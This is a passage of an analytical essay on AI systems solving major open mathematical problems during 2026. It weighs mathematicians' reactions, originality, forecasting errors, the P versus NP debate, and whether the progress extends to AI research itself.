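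The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the release. He described this in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short responses on a website about AI and mathematics. Mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. One of Sauer's is to replace a manifold, in unexpected contexts, with a certain layered object from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of systems. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert then extended that work in another paper. Both papers appeared in OpenAI's solutions to problems 207 and 335, two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

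Sauer's account is evidence that the model recombined existing ideas, because the trick was his and the papers were already in print. But much of his own work, as he describes it, consists of finding unexpected places to use that trick. If this is original when he does it, it's hard to see why it wouldn't be when a model does it, although the model did not have to invent the trick. His account is also more reliable on where the technique came from, which anyone can check, than on how creative the solutions are, since he was writing within days of the release.

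The Unique Games proof may be more than recombination, if Moshkovitz is right that its construction is completely new. But on the night of the release she told Aaronson that it felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", with a lot of name-dropping of earlier work. An expert may fail to recognise a construction because it is new, or because the paper explains it badly. A new construction would show that AI can do more than apply known techniques, but it is not necessarily a new theory, so it might still fall short of what Epoch AI was looking for.

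### Originality takes time to judge

In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers says that when a model's argument seems clever, it often turns out to have precedents, but that "quite a lot of perfectly good human mathematics" also consists of putting together existing knowledge and techniques. Litt similarly told Scientific American, about the first round of First Proof, that "nothing in math is totally without precedent." The magazine noted that judging whether a proof is original is even harder than judging whether it is correct.

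Choosing hard problems doesn't remove this difficulty. Bloom picked his 68 Erdős problems partly because he thought any solution would very probably contain important new ideas. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small tweak that everybody had missed, and that experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged old one. For example, one could describe GPT-6 Astra's short proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture either as a new idea or as a tweak that people had overlooked for decades.

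New theory can take much longer to recognise. Riemann's lecture appeared in print only in 1868, after his death. Avigad quotes Felix Klein's recollection that much of it seemed "dark and difficult to understand" to young mathematicians of the time, whereas later ones admired its clarity. Specialists have found no new theory in proofs that are weeks or months old, but this is therefore only weak evidence that there is none. Early praise for AI's originality is just as provisional. Gowers has suggested a test that allows for this delay, namely whether AI systems start to prove theorems by methods that are surprising at first but come to seem beautiful and natural.

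For now, the criticism that AI only recombines known techniques is a poor guide to which problems it can solve, since recombination may have been enough even for the Riemann hypothesis. The criticism is more relevant to what people gain from a solution. They can teach a new theory to students and apply it to problems its inventor never considered, but a clever arrangement of old techniques may be useful only once.

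### Good problems as a scarce resource

The complaint that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding would apply even if every AI proof were full of new ideas. Goedecke (2026) reports in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* that almost 5,000 mathematicians had signed the Fields medallists' declaration by 13 September. The complaint is older than these AI systems. Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with a remark by William Thurston, a Fields medallist who died in 2012, that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

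In his posts of 8 September, Tao (2026) says that a problem worth working on shows some sign of leading to further insights, and is neither too easy nor too hard for people to learn from attempting it. Good problems can therefore run out even though the supply of questions is infinite, and he thinks people are now mining them "in a non-renewable fashion". This is consistent with his view that most problems at the frontier are still unsolved, because an unsolved problem isn't necessarily a good one.

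Solving one problem used to lead to new ones. A person who spends two years on a conjecture learns exactly where the known methods fail, and those failures suggest new questions. If an AI system produces the proof in an afternoon, nobody has learned where the methods fail. Tao adds that once AI has removed the differences in difficulty within a field, mathematicians can no longer use those differences to locate promising problems. In his view, identifying such problems is now the bottleneck, rather than solving them.

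Tao holds mathematicians partly responsible for the confusion. They often presented solving famous problems as the serious purpose of their work, partly to impress the public and funding agencies, and understated the role of curiosity and play. Tao calls this a "polite fiction". It did little harm while only people could solve the problems, because people needed curiosity and play to solve them.

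He also expects mathematicians to become secretive. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, as happened with Navier–Stokes. In August, Litt had reported in *The End of Mathematics* (2026) that several colleagues were already unwilling to discuss unfinished work. Litt also observed that some of AI's results have a "last mile" flavour, in that they finish a problem after deep recent work by other people. Someone who describes a promising approach in a seminar therefore risks having someone else's model finish it.

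Litt also describes a lot of duplicated effort. Three groups proved a conjecture of Uriel Feige at almost the same time and in very similar ways, and two of them said that AI had found the proof. He puts the value of such work to mathematics at roughly the cost of the computing, plus the information that existing models can solve the problem.

This account supports Tao's worry better than a general argument would, because it describes how mathematicians are already behaving, but it is only one person's report of what colleagues told him. Litt's figures on MathOverflow, which show declines in both questions and answers, are harder to interpret, since he notes that the site had been losing users to other forums for years.

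Some mathematicians are more optimistic. In *Mathematicians*, the topologist Michael Freedman (2026) says that a problem AI solves entirely on its own "was not hard enough". He thinks people should leave the loose ends to AI and concentrate on the largest questions. But he also passes on a warning from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who gave up on P versus NP when he realised he couldn't tell working on it from doing nothing. People need problems of moderate difficulty to tell whether they are making progress, and AI is now solving those problems. Freedman's advice may suit established researchers, but it doesn't replace what Tao thinks is running out.

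The Association for Human Mathematics made a blunter, less persuasive version of the complaint when it condemned the October release on the grounds that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson compared this to G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those strange identities.

### Finding the right statement

Lists of open problems leave out the work of deciding what to ask. If Litt is right that crucial lemmas are often much harder to discover than to prove, a system that proves every statement people give it would still do only the easier part of some projects.

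In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a computer that starts from the axioms and applies the rules of logic forever, proving theorem after theorem. It could also produce open problems by conjecturing every possible statement in alphabetical order. Nobody would consider this good mathematics, so theorems and solved problems are at best an incomplete measure of what mathematicians value.

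Bessis ranks a theorem about algebraic structures called Garside categories as his second-best result, and calls it "shockingly easy to prove". The proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are right, and the preliminaries are easier still. But the creative work drained him so much that he never submitted the paper to a journal. An AI system given the finished statement in a benchmark could have proved it quickly, but that success would have left out most of what Bessis contributed.

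It is also hard to tell whether a new concept or question is any good. Goedecke, a software engineer, makes up the "Goedecke set", which contains every whole number whose digits add up to a prime. The set is well defined, but nobody has any reason to care about it. He thinks it can take mathematicians years or decades to learn which concepts are worth having. So there is no quick way to grade the questions an AI system asks, which makes its ability to ask them difficult to test.

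In September Litt thought AI systems were arguably still worse than people at asking questions and building theories. But he advised mathematicians not to rely on this advantage to sustain their profession, because the models improve much faster than universities adapt. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, asks what mathematicians want to make happen, because he thinks asking what will happen to mathematics is too passive. On this view, people would still decide which mathematics they cared about even if AI asked better questions. That answers the fear that mathematicians will have no role, but not Tao's worry, since people can't choose good problems in a field they no longer understand.

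### Learning from AI proofs

People can still learn from an AI proof after it has been found. On 9 October Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the clever new ideas in them could do all sorts of new things, some useful. He added that this depended on people understanding the proofs, or being content to leave that to AI as well.

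People have already built on several AI results, including the proof of Problem 1196, the unit distance disproof and OpenAI's October work on matrix multiplication. These results led to further work instead of only using up problems, so Tao's word "non-renewable" is too strong for them.

These examples may not be typical. In each case, people could take a fairly simple idea from the proof: choose divisors at random, let the degree of a field grow, or pack three multiplications into one. Extracting ideas from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose full written version is over 550 pages long, is much harder. Nobody has counted how many AI results have led to no further work, so these examples show that people can learn from AI proofs but not how often they do.

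The number theorist Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagreed on his blog, Persiflage, and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown it in the trash. He wrote that Conrad's view comes from a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. But Calegari did not treat the release as a substitute for understanding, and he ended his post with "Now the work on RH can begin." One reader added that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that mathematicians accept anyway. The comparison is imperfect, because the people who wrote each part of that proof understood their part.

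Amit Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, gives the most direct answer to the charge that AI has no ideas of its own. He says the systems he has worked with are "already producing beautiful new ideas" and do far more than carry out arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. He is describing his own experience, but the body of the essay gives no examples, so readers can't check whether specialists would agree that the ideas are new.

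Sahai concludes that the world will need more mathematicians. He imagines research groups spending a term or a year on one set of ideas from an AI system. His reason is partly practical. If an AI system designed a fusion power plant that worked on principles nobody had thought of, and proved that it was safe, the proof would hold only within a mathematical model of the plant. People would need to understand the model and the evidence for it before they could sensibly approve construction.

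It is less clear why anyone would spend a year on this under the current reward system. Litt worries that if universities keep rewarding people for papers and resolved conjectures, the best career strategy will be "playing the slot machine for conjectures", with nobody reading the results. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", similar to the credit traditionally given for solving an open problem. Such an explanation might have helped Yuen, who couldn't see why anyone would have thought of the approach in the quantum repetition proof.

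### Reactions in the first days

The hosts of Proofs and Prompts began publishing reactions two days after the October release. They wanted a record of the community's "gut feeling" and asked contributors to sign their names but leave out their affiliations and career stages.

Several contributors were astonished by the results. Tim Santens had considered the quasi-Riemann theorem "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in group theory on the list of solved problems. Wu had used ChatGPT many times on one of them, a question about an infinite group called Thompson's group F, and had expected a day like this to arrive about a year later than it did. Some people were still saying that the problems solved in their own fields were not so important, but Wu had "already passed that stage".

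Others were worried or sad. Nicholas Williams welcomed the new facts but felt that the ability to solve problems no longer distinguished mathematicians from other people. Williams added that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Henry Bradford was disoriented and feared that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

Henry Wilton was the angriest, although he cared about at least thirteen of the problems on the list. He described open problems as a resource mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, and wrote that "The value they have is the value we have given them." This is close to Tao's argument about scarcity. Wilton thought that if OpenAI wanted to destroy the mathematical community, the release would be a great way to do it. His reaction shows that someone can consider the results very important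 and still wish OpenAI had not released them this way.

The contributors chose to write in, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to do so, so the collection can't show what proportion of mathematicians hold each view. But it does show that specialists regarded some of the solved problems as central to their fields. Wu and Wilton, for example, singled out the Boone–Higman conjecture. The specialists' judgement of these problems is fairly reliable, because they had known the problems for years before AI solved them.

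Their first impressions of the proofs are worth much less. Wilton had only glanced at the papers. He thought their quality varied wildly and expected checking and digesting them to take months. Wu was reacting mainly to a list of results. Sauer, unusually, identified something specific in two of the solutions.

The Straits Times found mathematicians split between excitement and alarm, much like the website's readers. The mood may have changed quickly, since the day before the release Avigad had described the responses to AI on Proofs and Prompts and on Tao's blog as "generally positive and encouraging".

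## What the pattern implies about the growth of ability

Nine months before the October release, AI's best result was resolving a minor Erdős problem. About six weeks after the release, AI resolved the Riemann hypothesis. The table lists the most significant results at each stage of 2026, with costs where figures are available.

| Date | Result | Significance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Problem 728 | Minor, and solvable with known methods | – |
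| February | Aletheia's paper on constants in arithmetic geometry | Publishable in a research journal | – |
| April | Problem 1196 | Well known among specialists | One prompt |
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture | Good enough for the *Annals*, according to Gowers | – |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture | On Smale's list of 18 major problems | – |
| 1 August | Non-sofic groups and nine other results | Central questions in several fields | About $2,000, either each or in total |
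| 8 September | Navier–Stokes with a force | A Millennium Prize problem | Several million dollars |
| 6 October | Unique Games and the quasi-Riemann theorem | Among the biggest problems in their fields | $100 to $1,000 for an average result in the release |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Arguably the most famous open problem | – |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | A major problem in topology | – |

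AI's ability has grown less smoothly than the famous names of the problems suggest. Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, which is still open. Liu also notes that they expected the forced version of Navier–Stokes to be much easier than the unforced one. The amount of human help also varied. Barreto supplied no mathematical ideas for Problem 728, but Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof.

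Important results also came closer together as the year went on. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports an AI proof of a 2009 conjecture that limits how much faster quantum computers can answer yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson wrote that he could no longer post about every such result. Less than three weeks later, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) mentioned a new AI-assisted theorem about quantum proofs that would have been one of the top complexity theory results of 2025. The theorem had appeared only days before, yet he had to remind himself that it had happened. So the attention a result gets is a poor guide to how it compares with earlier ones.

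### Better models or more attempts

A series like this has two simple explanations. One is a rising threshold, where a model can solve nearly every problem below some level of difficulty and almost none above it, and each new model raises that level. The other is a wide scatter, where every problem has a small chance of being solved on each attempt, and people find more solutions because they make more attempts.

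If the scatter explanation is right, the best results can become more significant just because people make more attempts, even if the models don't improve. Suppose that one problem in 100 is central and that every attempt, on any problem, has a 1 per cent chance of success. After 1,000 attempts, there would be about ten solutions, probably none to a central problem. After 100,000 attempts, there would be about 1,000 solutions, including about ten to central problems.

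The table of results therefore can't tell us which explanation is right. But the two make different predictions about other things:

| | Rising threshold | Wide scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model again on a problem it solved | Usually succeeds | Usually fails |
| Similar models from different companies | Solve the same problems | Mostly solve different problems |
| Older models on newly solved problems | Usually fail | Do as well as new models |
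| Spending more on the same model | Soon stops helping | Keeps finding solutions at a similar rate |
| Mix of solved problems | Gets harder over time | Matches the mix of problems tried |

The best evidence on repeat success comes from Bloom's 68 conjectures, where GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in all ten attempts and failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others. This is much closer to a threshold, where the model solves a problem either reliably or not at all, than to occasional successes scattered across the problems.

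The same experiments also show that the threshold moved. The four other models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested each had one attempt at each of the two problems that Astra always solved, and all eight attempts failed. A fair comparison leaves out the two Astra runs that singled out these problems. Astra's other eight attempts all succeeded, and each cost less than the $300 that the other models had. If all five models had been equally good at these two problems, the chance of every success going to Astra would have been about 1 in 4,400. This is good evidence that Astra was better than the models before it, though only on two problems.

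Different companies' models have also solved the same problems. According to Liu, within days of OpenAI's unit distance result, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP differ, and OpenAI released one later the same day. Both proofs show that computing the permanent of an n-by-n table takes more operations than any fixed power of n. Ignoring constants, Anthropic's minimum is n raised to the cube root of log n, and OpenAI's is n raised to the fourth root of log n. The different bounds suggest that neither company simply copied the other's proof.

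Such coincidences would be rare if each success were a matter of luck among a huge number of problems. They are less surprising if both companies' models had recently become good enough to solve these problems. But the evidence is weaker because companies choose many of the same famous problems, and one company may hold a finished proof until a rival publishes. In the unit distance case, Anthropic may also have known by then that the conjecture was false, and discovering that was a large part of the difficulty.

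The evidence on cost is more mixed. The benchmark run on Bloom's conjectures solved two problems for roughly $20,000. About $200,000 of further attempts solved only three more, compared with about 20 at the original rate. But the further attempts did solve some problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more".

All of this fits a blurred threshold. Any given model is almost certain to solve some problems and has practically no chance of solving many others. For those in between, success depends partly on luck and on how much money is spent.

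The software around a model can also affect which problems it can solve. In Liu's account, GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in algebraic geometry, even with expert guidance. Pharos, a system built around the same model, found one by itself in 20 hours. Liu works on such systems and presents the case as one of several selected results, so it shows that this software can help but not how often it does.

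The mix of problems solved over the whole year fits a rising difficulty threshold, but the October release complicates this. OpenAI's model apparently had a higher success rate on the most important problems than on the others. If its successes had been scattered at random, the rates would have been similar. The difference is consistent with a threshold only if a problem's importance is not closely related to its difficulty for AI, which is plausible.

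These results support the conclusion that AI systems became much better at solving precisely stated problems during 2026, but they don't establish how fast that ability grew. We have no scale for comparing the step from Problem 728 to Problem 1196 with the step from Unique Games to the Riemann hypothesis. Spending also grew, from single prompts to 10,000 agents working at once. To measure the rate, someone would have to run successive models on the same unsolved problems with the same budget and software. OEIS Open comes closest to this, but its problems are mostly obscure.

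### Where AI does best

The successes are concentrated in mathematics, and Tao has a convincing explanation. In his Caltech lecture on 9 October, three days after OpenAI's release, he pointed out that mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, though they may disagree about which problems are interesting. A computer can also check a proof mechanically. Proofs need no laboratory or data from the physical world, and a great deal of the relevant literature is available digitally. A company can therefore train a model on huge numbers of attempts and reliably reward the correct ones. Tao thinks AI companies prioritized mathematics for these reasons.

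Tao contrasts this with tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data, where he considers AI's performance inadequate. He was originally scheduled to give the lecture in May, under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but he writes that recent events changed the talk significantly.

Progress is uneven within mathematics too. Number theory, combinatorics and theoretical computer science have produced many of the best-known successes, but nobody has published the number of attempts in each field, so we can't compare success rates. The clearest report of a gap is Calegari's guest post on Tao's blog, *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026). He calls the October release a watershed, but says that it made "barely a dent" in the general problems of functoriality and reciprocity, which are central to the Langlands programme.

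Calegari wrote before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which draws heavily on work from the Langlands programme. His observation may still hold, because using a theory to prove something else does not settle the theory's main conjectures. Those conjectures are hard to state in Lean, which could have kept companies from trying them. It is therefore unclear whether this gap reflects a limit of the models or the choice of which problems to try.

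### No clear boundary

In September Tao wrote that no clear frontier separates the problems AI can solve from the ones it can't. This counts against a threshold, because if there were one, it ought to be possible to say which problems are above it. Some problems are certainly too hard for AI, though, and some have no solution at all.

Tao's claim is compatible with a threshold because the difficulty of a problem for AI doesn't match anything mathematicians can easily observe beforehand. A problem's age, its fame and the effort already spent on it are unreliable guides, and so was the time people had needed to solve the First Proof problems. Mathematicians have to run a model to see that it consistently solves some problems and consistently fails on others.

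The limits of what AI systems can solve would be easier to find if companies published their models' failed attempts. Comparing failures from one model to the next would be one of the best ways to see how those limits change.

Tao also said in his lecture that most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved, "even with massive computational expenditure". About 91 per cent of the problems OpenAI tried in October produced no published result, though a typical attempt was fairly cheap. Most of Bloom's 68 conjectures also remained unsolved after $220,000 of attempts.

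But we can't infer much from this claim about how fast AI is improving. Tao himself notes that there are infinitely many mathematical problems and no limit to their difficulty. The frontier also moves forward whenever somebody solves a problem, so most problems there could remain unsolved however capable AI becomes. A fixed list is more informative, and the number of problems solved on Bloom's list rose from 5 to 17 in eight weeks.

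### How forecasts fared

Most forecasters expected much slower progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would reach 32 per cent on Epoch AI's original FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was already 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most others on the same forecasting panel.

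The original FrontierMath consists of hard problems with known answers, unlike Epoch AI's two newer benchmarks of open problems. AI reached 94 per cent on the original FrontierMath at about the time Astra scored 3 per cent on Bloom's conjectures. AI can therefore do almost perfectly on problems that people have solved and still fail on most open problems.

Forecasts about open problems were even less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7 per cent. He says this was partly because he expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights.

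Mathematicians and computer scientists did not do much better. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, lists his own predictions of when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In 2006 he predicted a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he predicted one by 2026. In January 2026 he more cautiously expected it to take another 10 to 20 years, which turned out to be far too late, just as his first prediction had been far too early. People had been making progress as well. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

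At a dinner on 19 November, somebody asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He told them not to be sure of such things any more. He learned of the proof the next morning.

Forecasts of AI progress in general also tended to be too slow, with some exceptions. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, a new model was already estimated to succeed half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, although this estimate was very uncertain, with a range from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts much too conservative. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in 2025, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that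 measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this to 75 per cent.

These errors are a good reason to distrust confident claims that a particular problem is decades away. They are a weaker reason to expect the next solution soon, because forecasters can overcorrect. For example, Todd admits that his prediction of AI companies' revenue, which he made after seeing how fast things were moving, may be too high.

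### P versus NP

The most prominent disagreement about what comes next is over P versus NP. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. The kind of theorem AI had begun to prove changed his mind. Proving P ≠ NP requires showing that no fast algorithm exists for certain problems. OpenAI had just proved a similar limit for matrix multiplication, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than resolving P versus NP. Experts had also long regarded VP versus VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP.

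Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, disagrees. In the blog's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but still believes P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find by itself. He kept this view after the Riemann proof, and in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), also on the blog, he advises readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon.

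Fortnow's view has some support from theorems about which methods can't work. An "oracle" is a hypothetical device that instantly answers some fixed type of question. If every computer had access to the same oracle, P would equal NP for some choices of oracle but not for others. Any argument that would work equally well with every oracle therefore can't settle whether P equals NP, and this rules out many standard techniques. If AI can only recombine techniques like these, it will fail to settle the question.

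But such theorems rule out particular kinds of argument, not every combination of known ideas. Fortnow's past forecast is also a reason for caution. In a 2022 article, he described a dream of having AI fill in the details of his proofs and check them, but thought it was a long way off. He now writes that he failed to imagine AI would be finding the proofs themselves in less than five years.

The results of 2026 favour Aaronson insofar as they make an early proof more plausible than it was in January. They can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how much harder P versus NP is than the problems AI can currently solve. Even on the warm-up problem, VP versus VNP, much remains to be proved, since the bounds are only slightly higher than a fixed power of n, far below the exponential growth many experts expect.

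### Does the trend carry over to other work?

Some people see mathematics as a preview of what will happen elsewhere. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument has four main steps:

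1. AI has become extremely good at well-defined problems whose answers can be checked, mainly through persistence and an ability to connect ideas from different areas.
2. Much of AI research consists of such problems. A researcher proposes a change to how a model learns, then tests whether the model improves.
3. AI companies care about whether a method works more than about why, so the lack of new theory that disappoints mathematicians would matter much less to them.
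4. Once AI can do this research, progress will speed up enough to overcome its weaknesses in other fields.

Patel accepts that AI has progressed most in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to verify. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions". Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He also cites METR, which evaluates AI systems and spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

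The record in mathematics supports the first step well. It gives some support to the third, since recombining known techniques was enough to solve very hard problems. It provides much less evidence about the second, because results are easier to check in mathematics. A computer can check most Lean proofs quickly, but finding out whether a new training method works on a large model may require an expensive training run. The fourth step has no counterpart in the mathematical results, which don't show that solving problems made the AI systems better at solving the next ones.

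Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that fourth step. In a conversation published as Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he says the main question is whether better AI could keep improving AI research with a fixed supply of computing power and data. If it could, a decade of progress might take six months. He thinks there is too little evidence for this and puts the chance of it happening in the next three years at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent, while Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent.

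Some direct evidence also suggests that ability on well-defined tests doesn't fully carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80 per cent of the time with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The gap doesn't contradict the rapid progress on benchmarks, but it suggests that real research tasks are messier than the tests, even inside AI companies.

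Patel agrees with part of this criticism. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he answers a reader who uses AI every day at work and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. He says he has long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. A mathematical problem seldom exposes this weakness, because a model can be given the full statement at the start and doesn't have to learn an employer's habits over several months. The mathematical results are therefore better evidence for rapid progress on other well-defined, easily checked problems, such as some kinds of programming and algorithm design, than for when AI will be able to do most jobs.
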